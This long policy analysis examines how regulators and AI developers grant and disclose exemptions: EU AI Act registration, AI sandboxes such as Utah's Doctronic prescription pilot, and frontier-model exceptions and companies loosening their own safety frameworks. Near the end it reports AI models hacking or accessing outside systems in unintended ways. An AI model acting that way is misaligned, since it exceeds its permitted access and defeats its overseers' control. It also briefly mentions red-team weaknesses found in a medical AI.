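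According to the amending law, the shorter entry is cheaper and more proportionate. The law also acknowledges that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and notes that providers must still document their assessments and that authorities can request them. This is a weak argument for deleting the reasons, because Halm has to write the full assessment anyway and a short summary would add little work. A summary might, however, expose commercial details or give critics something to quote.

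The burden argument is somewhat stronger for the list of countries, because a provider would have to update it whenever it entered a new market. But without the list, a Polish authority that finds Halm's entry cannot tell from the register whether the software is on sale in Poland. EDRi argues that the change will make it hard for rights groups to track a technology across countries.

The condition is still worth having. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so researchers will be able to count how often companies rely on each condition and find entries where the stated purpose does not seem to fit. The FAA's searchable table of drone waivers allows less analysis than this.

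Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there contain even less information. The European Commission's *Article 49* leaves out of them the condition that the provider relies on, so an official who opens an entry cannot see the legal basis for the exemption without requesting the assessment. The article also refers to a deleted item on countries. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it leaves unclear whether providers of these systems have to name the countries.

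### A duty to register before the register opens

The amending law postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the test in Article 6(3). The law did not postpone the duty to register, which is in the fifth section.

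Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* concludes that the duty to register formally remained applicable from August 2, 2026. But the database was unfinished, and the Commission had postponed its launch to the second half of 2027, as Henning (2026) reported for the news site Euractiv in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. The Commission has put up a trial version of the website, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* there confirm that self-exempted systems must be registered.

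If Halm launched its software in September 2026, it would formally have had to register a conclusion under a test that did not yet apply, in a database that was not yet open. An authority could hardly fine it for failing to do so. But until the database opens, the public cannot look up which companies have exempted themselves. The Commission's original proposal would have made a similar situation permanent.

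The delay may also leave lasting gaps in the register. Companies must register a system before putting it on the market, but the law does not clearly require them to register products already on sale. Most of the Act will apply to high-risk systems launched before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. EDRi warns that the lighter rules for earlier systems encourage companies to launch early. A company that sells a ranking tool in 2027 may not need to claim an exemption, so a missing entry in 2028 would not show that the company had breached a duty to register.

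## What AI sandboxes must publish

The AI Act lets some companies exempt themselves, but in a regulatory sandbox, a government agency holds a file with the request, the conditions and the results. The laws that create AI sandboxes differ greatly in how much of that file the public can read.

| What an outsider wants to know | EU sandboxes | Utah | Proposed US SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | No duty to name companies | Public list | Company's own website, report to Congress |
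| Which rule the company may depart from | No duty to publish for each company | Signed agreement, online | Federal Register notice for some waivers only |
| On what conditions | Sandbox plan, with no duty to publish | Signed agreement, online | Written agreement, with no duty to publish |
| What went wrong | Yearly report or an abstract of it | Summaries that the state posts | Report to Congress |
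| How it ended | Exit report, if company and authority agree | Final report to the state, with no clear duty to publish | Final report to the government, with no duty to publish |

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

Suppose Halm, the invented recruitment software company, wants to test its feature for ranking applicants. Halm and a national authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, conditions and length. *Article 57* of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, bars the authorities from fining Halm for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance, it cannot fine Halm under the law it enforces either.

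This protection is narrower than an exemption, because the rules still apply. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that Halm cannot reduce. Halm also remains liable for any damage, so an applicant harmed by the ranking could still claim compensation.

Article 57 does not require anyone to publish the plan or to name Halm. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, must keep a public list of sandboxes, but that list does not include the companies in them.

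When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what Halm did, the results and the lessons. The public can read it only if Halm and the authority both agree. Even the Commission needs Halm's agreement to see it, although the Commission is supposed to learn from sandboxes across the EU. Halm can use the report, even if it is never published, as evidence that its product complies with the law. The bodies that check products must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent.

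The main public source will be the annual report that each national authority must write, starting a year after its sandbox opens. The report has to cover incidents, lessons learnt and any recommended changes to the law. But the authority may put only an abstract online, and Article 57 does not require the abstract to mention incidents. The amendment also gave governments until August 2, 2027, a year longer than before, to have a sandbox running. If a country opens its first sandbox on that date, its first report will not be due until August 2028.

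The amendment also lets the AI Office open its own EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises directly, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority. The chapter's references to national authorities apply to the AI Office "where relevant", so the Office would presumably have to publish annual reports too. Those reports would go to the Office itself and to a board of national representatives, so the board would be the only official recipient outside the Office.

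### What Utah puts online

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by the legislature in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a public page lists every pilot with its date, length, the relief granted and a link to the signed agreement. The legislature also requires the office to report on its agreements and findings to a committee before November 30 each year, and that report is public.

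According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page, the office treats application materials as protected records, and companies can also claim business confidentiality. Some details of an application can still become public, because an agreement can reproduce the company's proposal.

Utah has posted online its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The online copy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still headed "draft", but the parties signed the 12-month contract on October 23 and 24, 2025.

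### The rule that Utah relaxed for Doctronic

A Utah patient whose blood pressure prescription has run out normally needs a licensed professional to renew it. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI send a pharmacist a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Much of the relief is a promise of enforcement discretion. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The Division also promises not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being named as the prescriber, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with another healthcare provider.

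That clause is hard to reconcile with the office's own FAQ, which assures patients that named professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards "are untouched". The standards still exist and patients can still sue, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of those standards against the doctor whose name is on the prescription. Patients can find this out only because Utah publishes the contract as well as the summary.

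### Doctronic's safeguards

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic compares the details with a national prescription network, and a doctor takes over if the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It can approve the renewal or pass the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

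The amount of human checking falls in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The agreement also lists every drug the AI may renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number at 191, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. A doctor or pharmacist can go through the list and object to a particular drug, which is much easier than judging the AI.

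The office has since removed two drugs, the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. It has also tightened the first phase by requiring Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can move to the next phase, so allergy renewals no longer count towards the threshold for heart drugs. The FAQ lists these changes without reasons. Anyone who reads only the original agreement will see the old drug list and threshold.

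Outsiders may also struggle to tell which terms apply now. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires a doctor to review all of them. Either the article is wrong or the terms have changed, and a dated history of amendments would show which.

### Doctronic's reports and results

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and a random sample of cases with personal details removed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The agreement sets no deadline for reporting harm, while NHTSA gave Zoox one business day to report an injury. Utah's newer pilots, in which an AI can start a treatment, have a 24-hour deadline for reporting severe events.

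About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team hired to attack the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefit to patients because it and Doctronic had agreed to collect less data at first and to concentrate on safety.

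Results for the first five months followed in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the doctor who checked the recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would agree with about 66 of those approvals, and about two would remain in doubt after the second opinion. Doctors would think the AI was right about 19 of the 28 requests it did not approve and too cautious about the other nine.

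The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The office has started an independent review.

It is also unclear whether 91% was good enough, because the sandbox agreement makes the doctors' agreement rate a benchmark for the first phase but sets no pass mark. For the newer pilots, the FAQ gives a minimum of 95%, which Doctronic would meet on the combined figure but not on the first doctor's opinion. Publishing a threshold and a definition of agreement would have prevented this ambiguity.

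These figures are still much better than what the public had at the start. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* repeated Doctronic's claim that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote that study, which did not test prescription renewals.

### The medical board found out late

The pilot went live in December 2025, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026, more than ten weeks after signing the agreement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its letter dates the agreement to January 6, the day of the announcement. The board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

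The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the state declined to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

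In the deterrence model's terms, the board was an ideal reader because it could recognise a weak safeguard and had a professional stake in the outcome. It could not stop the pilot, but it changed the procedure. The office now takes clinical proposals to a joint working group with the board before approving them. The board might have achieved this before the launch if Utah had published the application, or at least the agreement, on time.

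Utah has become faster at posting its agreements. It signed one with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, in mid-March 2026 and posted it about two weeks later, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### Federal law and the newer pilots

Utah can relax only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law also technically prevents AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's pilot therefore depends on relief from Utah, granted in a signed contract with conditions and an end date, and on the FDA's enforcement discretion, which has no entry in Utah's list of pilots.

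The same gap affects Nolla Health, whose AI can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes law professor Sara Gerke, who asks whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA cleared it before the pilot began. An outsider cannot answer these questions from the state's approval alone.

Nolla's pilot also shows why a summary is a poor substitute for the contract. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a first stage in which one doctor approves each prescription, for up to 100 patients, but the state's FAQ describes checks by two independent doctors for pilots of this type. Patients have to read the agreement to find out how many doctors will check their prescription.

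Utah's record is weakest on how pilots end. In December 2024 the state signed an agreement giving modest relief to ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company got 30 days to correct the problem if the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *ElizaChat*, describes parental consent, risk checks and a duty to report regularly, but it gives no results, so parents in a participating school district cannot learn there how often the app missed a child in distress.

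Doctronic must give the state a final report within 30 days of the end of its agreement. The report must cover harm, complaints and lawsuits, but the agreement does not require the office to publish it. Members of the public could request it under Utah's records law.

### Texas, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Texas opened its AI sandbox to applicants under a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months and must report every quarter to the state's technology department. The department sends the legislature an annual report with the number of participants and the overall results. Because this report is aggregate, it does not show which company is exempt from which rule.

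South Korea has run sandboxes for new technology since 2019, and its approach is closer to Utah's. The ministries announce approvals by company and product, usually with the conditions attached, and a government website collects them. An exemption for a trial typically lasts two years and can be extended once. Readers can follow an individual exemption, though the announcements come from ministries that want to promote the scheme.

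The AI Airlock, run by the UK medicines regulator, brings together companies, regulators and health service experts to work out how to test medical AI, for example how to detect when a system invents a finding. The regulator named the products in its first group and published a report on the lessons after the pilot. It had less reason for secrecy than Utah or Texas because the Airlock lifts no rules, so nobody could accuse it of excusing a company from a safety requirement.

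### A federal waiver under the SANDBOX Act

The proposed federal scheme would be much broader than any of these. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) as S. 2750 on September 10, 2025. It would let companies ask the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify almost any federal agency's rules or guidance that affect an AI product or an AI-based way of working.

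Tarn, the maker of the driverless van, could then avoid NHTSA's ordinary exemption procedure. It would instead send the director an application that lists the mirror and windshield rules, the expected benefits, the risks and its plan to reduce those risks. The director would pass this to NHTSA within 14 days. NHTSA would have to consult the private sector and technical experts. The public could comment on the general procedure and criteria before the programme starts, but the bill provides no public comment period for individual applications.

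NHTSA would weigh the risks against a wide range of benefits, including jobs and Tarn's own efficiency. Unlike the low-emission ground that Tarn used before, the bill sets no minimum level of safety. It describes the tests as "on a limited basis" but doesn't cap the number of vans, while the ordinary exemption covers at most 2,500 a year.

NHTSA would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the director would presume that the agency had no objection and could proceed. An agency that decides must write down the foreseeable risks, and other clauses depend on that document. Tarn's agreement must contain terms to reduce those risks, and Tarn's notice to consumers must warn of them. The bill also lists the document among the decisions that people can challenge in court. The bill does not explain what would replace the document if NHTSA missed the deadline and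 never wrote it.

Refusing would take more work than approving. NHTSA would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that was, and why it could not approve part of the request. Tarn could then appeal to the director, who could overrule NHTSA. Prat's theory of officials who fear criticism gives a reason to make them explain refusals, but here NHTSA would have to justify a refusal much more fully than a grant, and the director's programme exists to encourage AI.

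A waiver would last two years and Tarn could renew it four times, for ten years in total. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or Tarn had broken its agreement and not fixed the breach. The programme would end after 12 years, so one company could operate without a rule for most of that time.

Tarn would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair practice. The 72 hours would start when the incident occurred, even if Tarn discovered it later. If Tarn broke its agreement, it would have at least 30 days to correct the problem before the director could revoke the waiver. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

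### Where a SANDBOX Act waiver would appear

The bill requires a Federal Register notice only for waivers that the director proposes. Other companies can apply to use such a waiver, so the notice is partly an invitation. The bill requires no notice, before or after the decision, when a company requests a waiver for itself, so the public would have to rely on other documents.

| Document | Names the company? | Lists the waived rule? | Must it be public? |
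|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register notice | No, it covers waivers the director proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Notice on the company's website | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, if the product goes to consumers |
| Annual report to Congress | Yes | Yes | The bill does not say |
| Yearly message to Congress on rules to change | Not required | Yes, with the number of waivers | Yes, in the Congressional Record |

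The website notice would help a customer who already deals with Tarn, but it would be a poor registry because anyone counting waivers would have to know which companies to look up. It would also miss waivers for methods that a company uses internally. The bill allows these waivers, but the notice duty applies only to products and services that a company offers to consumers.

The annual report to Congress must name each recipient, describe any harm to the public and include all materials from applicants and agencies. If Congress put the whole report online, outsiders would have something close to a set of dockets, though up to a year late. But the bill does not require publication, and it protects companies from having to disclose trade secrets publicly.

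The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Cruz introduced it. The CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on crypto markets, has a similar clause on "AI Innovation Labs" that would let financial companies test AI projects under their federal regulators with relief from some rules. Each bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### How much confidentiality does learning require?

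Supporters see sandboxes as a way to find out whether an old rule still makes sense. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's office, told Fierce Healthcare that applicants typically argue lawmakers probably never meant to block their kind of product. To test that argument, an official needs to hear about failures, and a company may be less frank if its competitors and critics will read every report. Publishing a full account of the weaknesses that the outside team found in Doctronic's system might also help someone obtain drugs by deception.

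Critics fear that waivers will become unexamined deregulation, and the SANDBOX Act gives them good grounds. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on it under a fast-track procedure with little debate. The evidence of safety would come largely from the companies' own reports. If those reports stayed private, the public could not check the tests used to justify a permanent change.

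The argument for frankness is strongest for raw test data and early failures. It is much weaker for the company's name, the relaxed rule and the conditions, which are settled before the test has produced any failures to hide. Utah publishes these for every pilot and still attracts applicants. Since it announced the Doctronic agreement, it has approved pilots with at least four more companies: Legion Health, Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. The number is small, and start-ups may welcome the attention, but these approvals count against the idea that publishing the terms would leave a sandbox without applicants.

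Results are a harder case because companies have the most to lose from publishing them. One option is to keep detailed reports confidential during the test and publish the main figures when it ends, or earlier if the company asks for a renewal or the government wants to change the rule for everyone. The EU's consent rule for exit reports instead lets a company keep a bad result from the public, and even from the Commission, while using a good one to get its product approved sooner.

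## Exceptions open to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have no equivalent of NHTSA's Part 555, under which a named company asks to leave out a safeguard and the regulator publishes its answer. The closest equivalent is an EU procedure that lets a developer argue that its very large model is not especially risky. Most other exceptions either cover a whole class of developers or are made by the developer itself.

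| Who makes the exception | Examples | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A government, for one company | EU decision that a very large model poses no systemic risk | The model's absence from a list |
| A legislature, for a class | Developers below a revenue threshold, academic research | The law, but not who relies on it |
| The company | Redacting a safety report, loosening its own safety rules, giving chosen users a less restricted model | What the law requires or the company volunteers |

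### Who escapes the state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

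Suppose Brask, an invented AI developer, has revenue of $480 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, thanks to a new frontier model. Under SB 53, it counts as a smaller developer for the whole of 2027. It needs no framework and doesn't have to summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, but it must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine if Brask ignores those duties.

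The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Brask shows that a company can be at the frontier while its revenue is still below the threshold. Companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed the revenue or computing-power threshold, since SB 53 has no procedure for certifying who is covered. Outsiders can often find a company's revenue but rarely know how much computing power it used. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

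New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment narrowed the group of large developers by replacing a computing-power test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the law exempts academic research and that the final version does not require outside audits.

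Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Every large developer gets the same extra year without applying for it.

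### What developers may withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer decides this without asking the state, whereas Zoox had to ask NHTSA to keep its map of routes confidential.

The law requires the published version to describe what kind of information was redacted and why, as far as the developer can do so without revealing the secret. The developer must keep the full text for five years, which should help the Attorney General if a redaction is disputed in court. Illinois takes a similar approach to audits. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), companies must publish redacted audit reports and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

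The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which developer had an incident or whether one developer had all of them.

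### Can a state excuse one developer?

SB 53 does not let any official waive a duty for a particular company, and the New York and Illinois laws, which borrow heavily from it, do not appear to either. But only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so a developer faces none if the Attorney General decides not to sue. The law does not require a public record of that decision.

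California also lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of the state's. The emergency services office must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal standards, and failing to meet them violates state law. The regulation would be public, but SB 53 does not require the office to publish the declarations. In New York, a new office in the financial services department may similarly approve federal rules as alternative standards for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. That office can also write its own rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

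Under the least visible exception, a single sentence near the end of SB 53, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose a defence agency hires Brask, by now a large developer, to supply a model to several contractors and forbids it to reveal that the model exists. SB 53 would normally require Brask to publish a report on the model, but Brask could argue that the contract prevents this. No state official has to approve the argument, and Brask does not have to tell anyone that it is relying on the exception.

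The word "strictly" probably means that the exception applies only when a contract makes compliance impossible, not just awkward. A federal agency can still put such a clause in one company's contract and not in its rivals' contracts. If the contract is secret, Californians cannot find out that the exception exists or judge whether it was necessary.

### Arguing that a very large model is safe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.

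Article 52 lets the developer contest the presumption in its notification by providing well-supported arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A model trained with enormous compute only to predict the next frame of a video might be a candidate, if it counted as general-purpose. The Commission can accept or reject the arguments. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

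If the Commission accepts the arguments, it in effect exempts one company's model from the extra duties. But the Act requires the Commission to publish only a list of the models that do pose systemic risk, so the exempted model does not appear. The Commission may also protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. If independent researchers estimate that Brask used 3 × 10^25 operations but cannot find its model on the list, they cannot tell from the list whether the Commission accepted Brask's arguments, Brask failed to notify the Commission, or their own estimate is wrong. The Act does not require anyone to publish the arguments or the reasons for accepting them.

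The EU AI Act also makes exceptions for whole classes of models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers also have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

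### Lighter duties for similar models

Most leading developers plan to meet the EU's extra duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, so releasing a slightly cheaper version of last month's model should not require repeating every test.

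The comparison model must normally have been through the code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about it to make a fair comparison. The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question, such as help with cyberattacks:

- It creates no materially different ways for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on relevant quick tests of dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
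- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

This resembles NHTSA's question of whether a vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one, except that the developer answers it. If the answer is yes, the developer can skip the independent evaluators that the code otherwise expects. It must justify this in its report to the AI Office, so an official can check the claim. But when a developer judges its own model safe enough in this way, the code also excuses it from publishing a summary of that report.

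Small increases in capability can also add up. A developer might treat a 2% increase as negligible, but after ten such increases the model would be about 22% more capable than the original. The second condition prevents this only if the developer keeps comparing new versions with the model that went through the full assessment.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has no comparable law for frontier models. Instead, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no regulatory requirements.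 Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now agreed on with the government's AI task force.

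| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

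Outsiders will find it hard to tell when a company has departed from most of these promises. The January standards are internal, so a company can comply by setting itself an easy standard. A company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting has not broken its promise if the meeting is delayed until March. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The roadmap is more useful, because the company has to announce it and readers can later compare it with what happened.

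Neither the accord nor the new deadlines create a public record of departures. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board committee. The task force may learn more in private. At its first meeting in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also commissioned a study of AI risk that will cover model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

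Until there is a firmer arrangement, the public depends on the companies and the press for information. The accord's first layer requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access outside systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed such an incident before signing. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

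State law may give the accord a little force. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. California could seek to penalise a large developer for falsely announcing that an auditor had approved its controls, but not for failing to hire an auditor.

### When a company relaxes its own safety framework

The same law gives more weight to company frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and notes that they include conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Those conditions are often vague, which makes it harder to show that a company has broken its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted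 from other high-risk industries and found that companies generally do not specify the capabilities at which they would pause.

Three of the best-known frameworks have also contained an explicit way out if a competitor is less careful.

| Framework | What the company may do | Who decides | Promise to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | The board approves policy changes, after consulting a trust that helps choose directors | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
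| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse them | Publicly acknowledge the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Internal governance bodies | None specific to this case |

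Anthropic's version relies on the usual justification that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small once a rival had released a dangerous model. But small contributions can add up across the industry. Suppose the first reckless release creates 10 units of risk, and five other developers then relax their safeguards and add 2 units each. Each can say that it added little, but together they have doubled the risk. OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent this. It requires the company to confirm that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the rival, but only OpenAI judges whether it has done so.

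Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its policy. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also drops the earlier commitment to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic explained the change publicly, arguing in part that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. Critics thought the company had abandoned its central promise when it became hard to keep. Anthropic can now do some things without an exception that would have required one under the old text.

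SB 53 gives developers a reason to rewrite their frameworks rather than break them. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. A developer that rewrites its framework commits no violation if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later. The justification is still valuable because it is the closest thing in US law to a public statement of reasons for relaxing a frontier safeguard.

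### Departures that became public

Companies have published few departures from their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some tests. It judged that neither lapse had made its models meaningfully less safe. Such disclosures are useful, but these lapses were minor and admitting them did the company little harm.

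Outsiders have raised the more serious cases, and the companies have usually replied that the rule did not apply. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, it said the model was not a frontier model. Google labelled its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In both cases the company exempted itself by choosing a category for its product, much as Halm did with its recruitment software.

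A dispute in February 2026 tested California's new law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for such models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

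The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's safety report. In the deterrence model's terms, an outsider examined the release and believed it had recognised a breach. But only California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty, and a company that wrote an ambiguous rule can argue for the reading that suits it.

### Chosen users with fewer restrictions

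Developers also make exceptions for their customers. A hospital's security team may need help finding weaknesses in its own network, but a general-release model may refuse because a criminal could make the same request. Some developers therefore vet certain users and give them a model that refuses less. In these cases the developer acts as the regulator, since it wrote the safeguard and decides who is exempt from it.

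Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to set criteria for sharing such a version with trusted users, and to show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and keeping logs, would give equivalent assurance. This equivalence requirement is close to the FAA's test for a drone waiver. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and businesses can request access for their teams.

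Developers describe these schemes in general terms, and OpenAI also explains how to apply. The public cannot look up every recipient, which safeguards were relaxed for each one, or how many applicants were rejected. Developers have a good reason to withhold recipients' names, because a list would show thieves whose accounts to steal. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold how many users have access or how often a company has revoked it.

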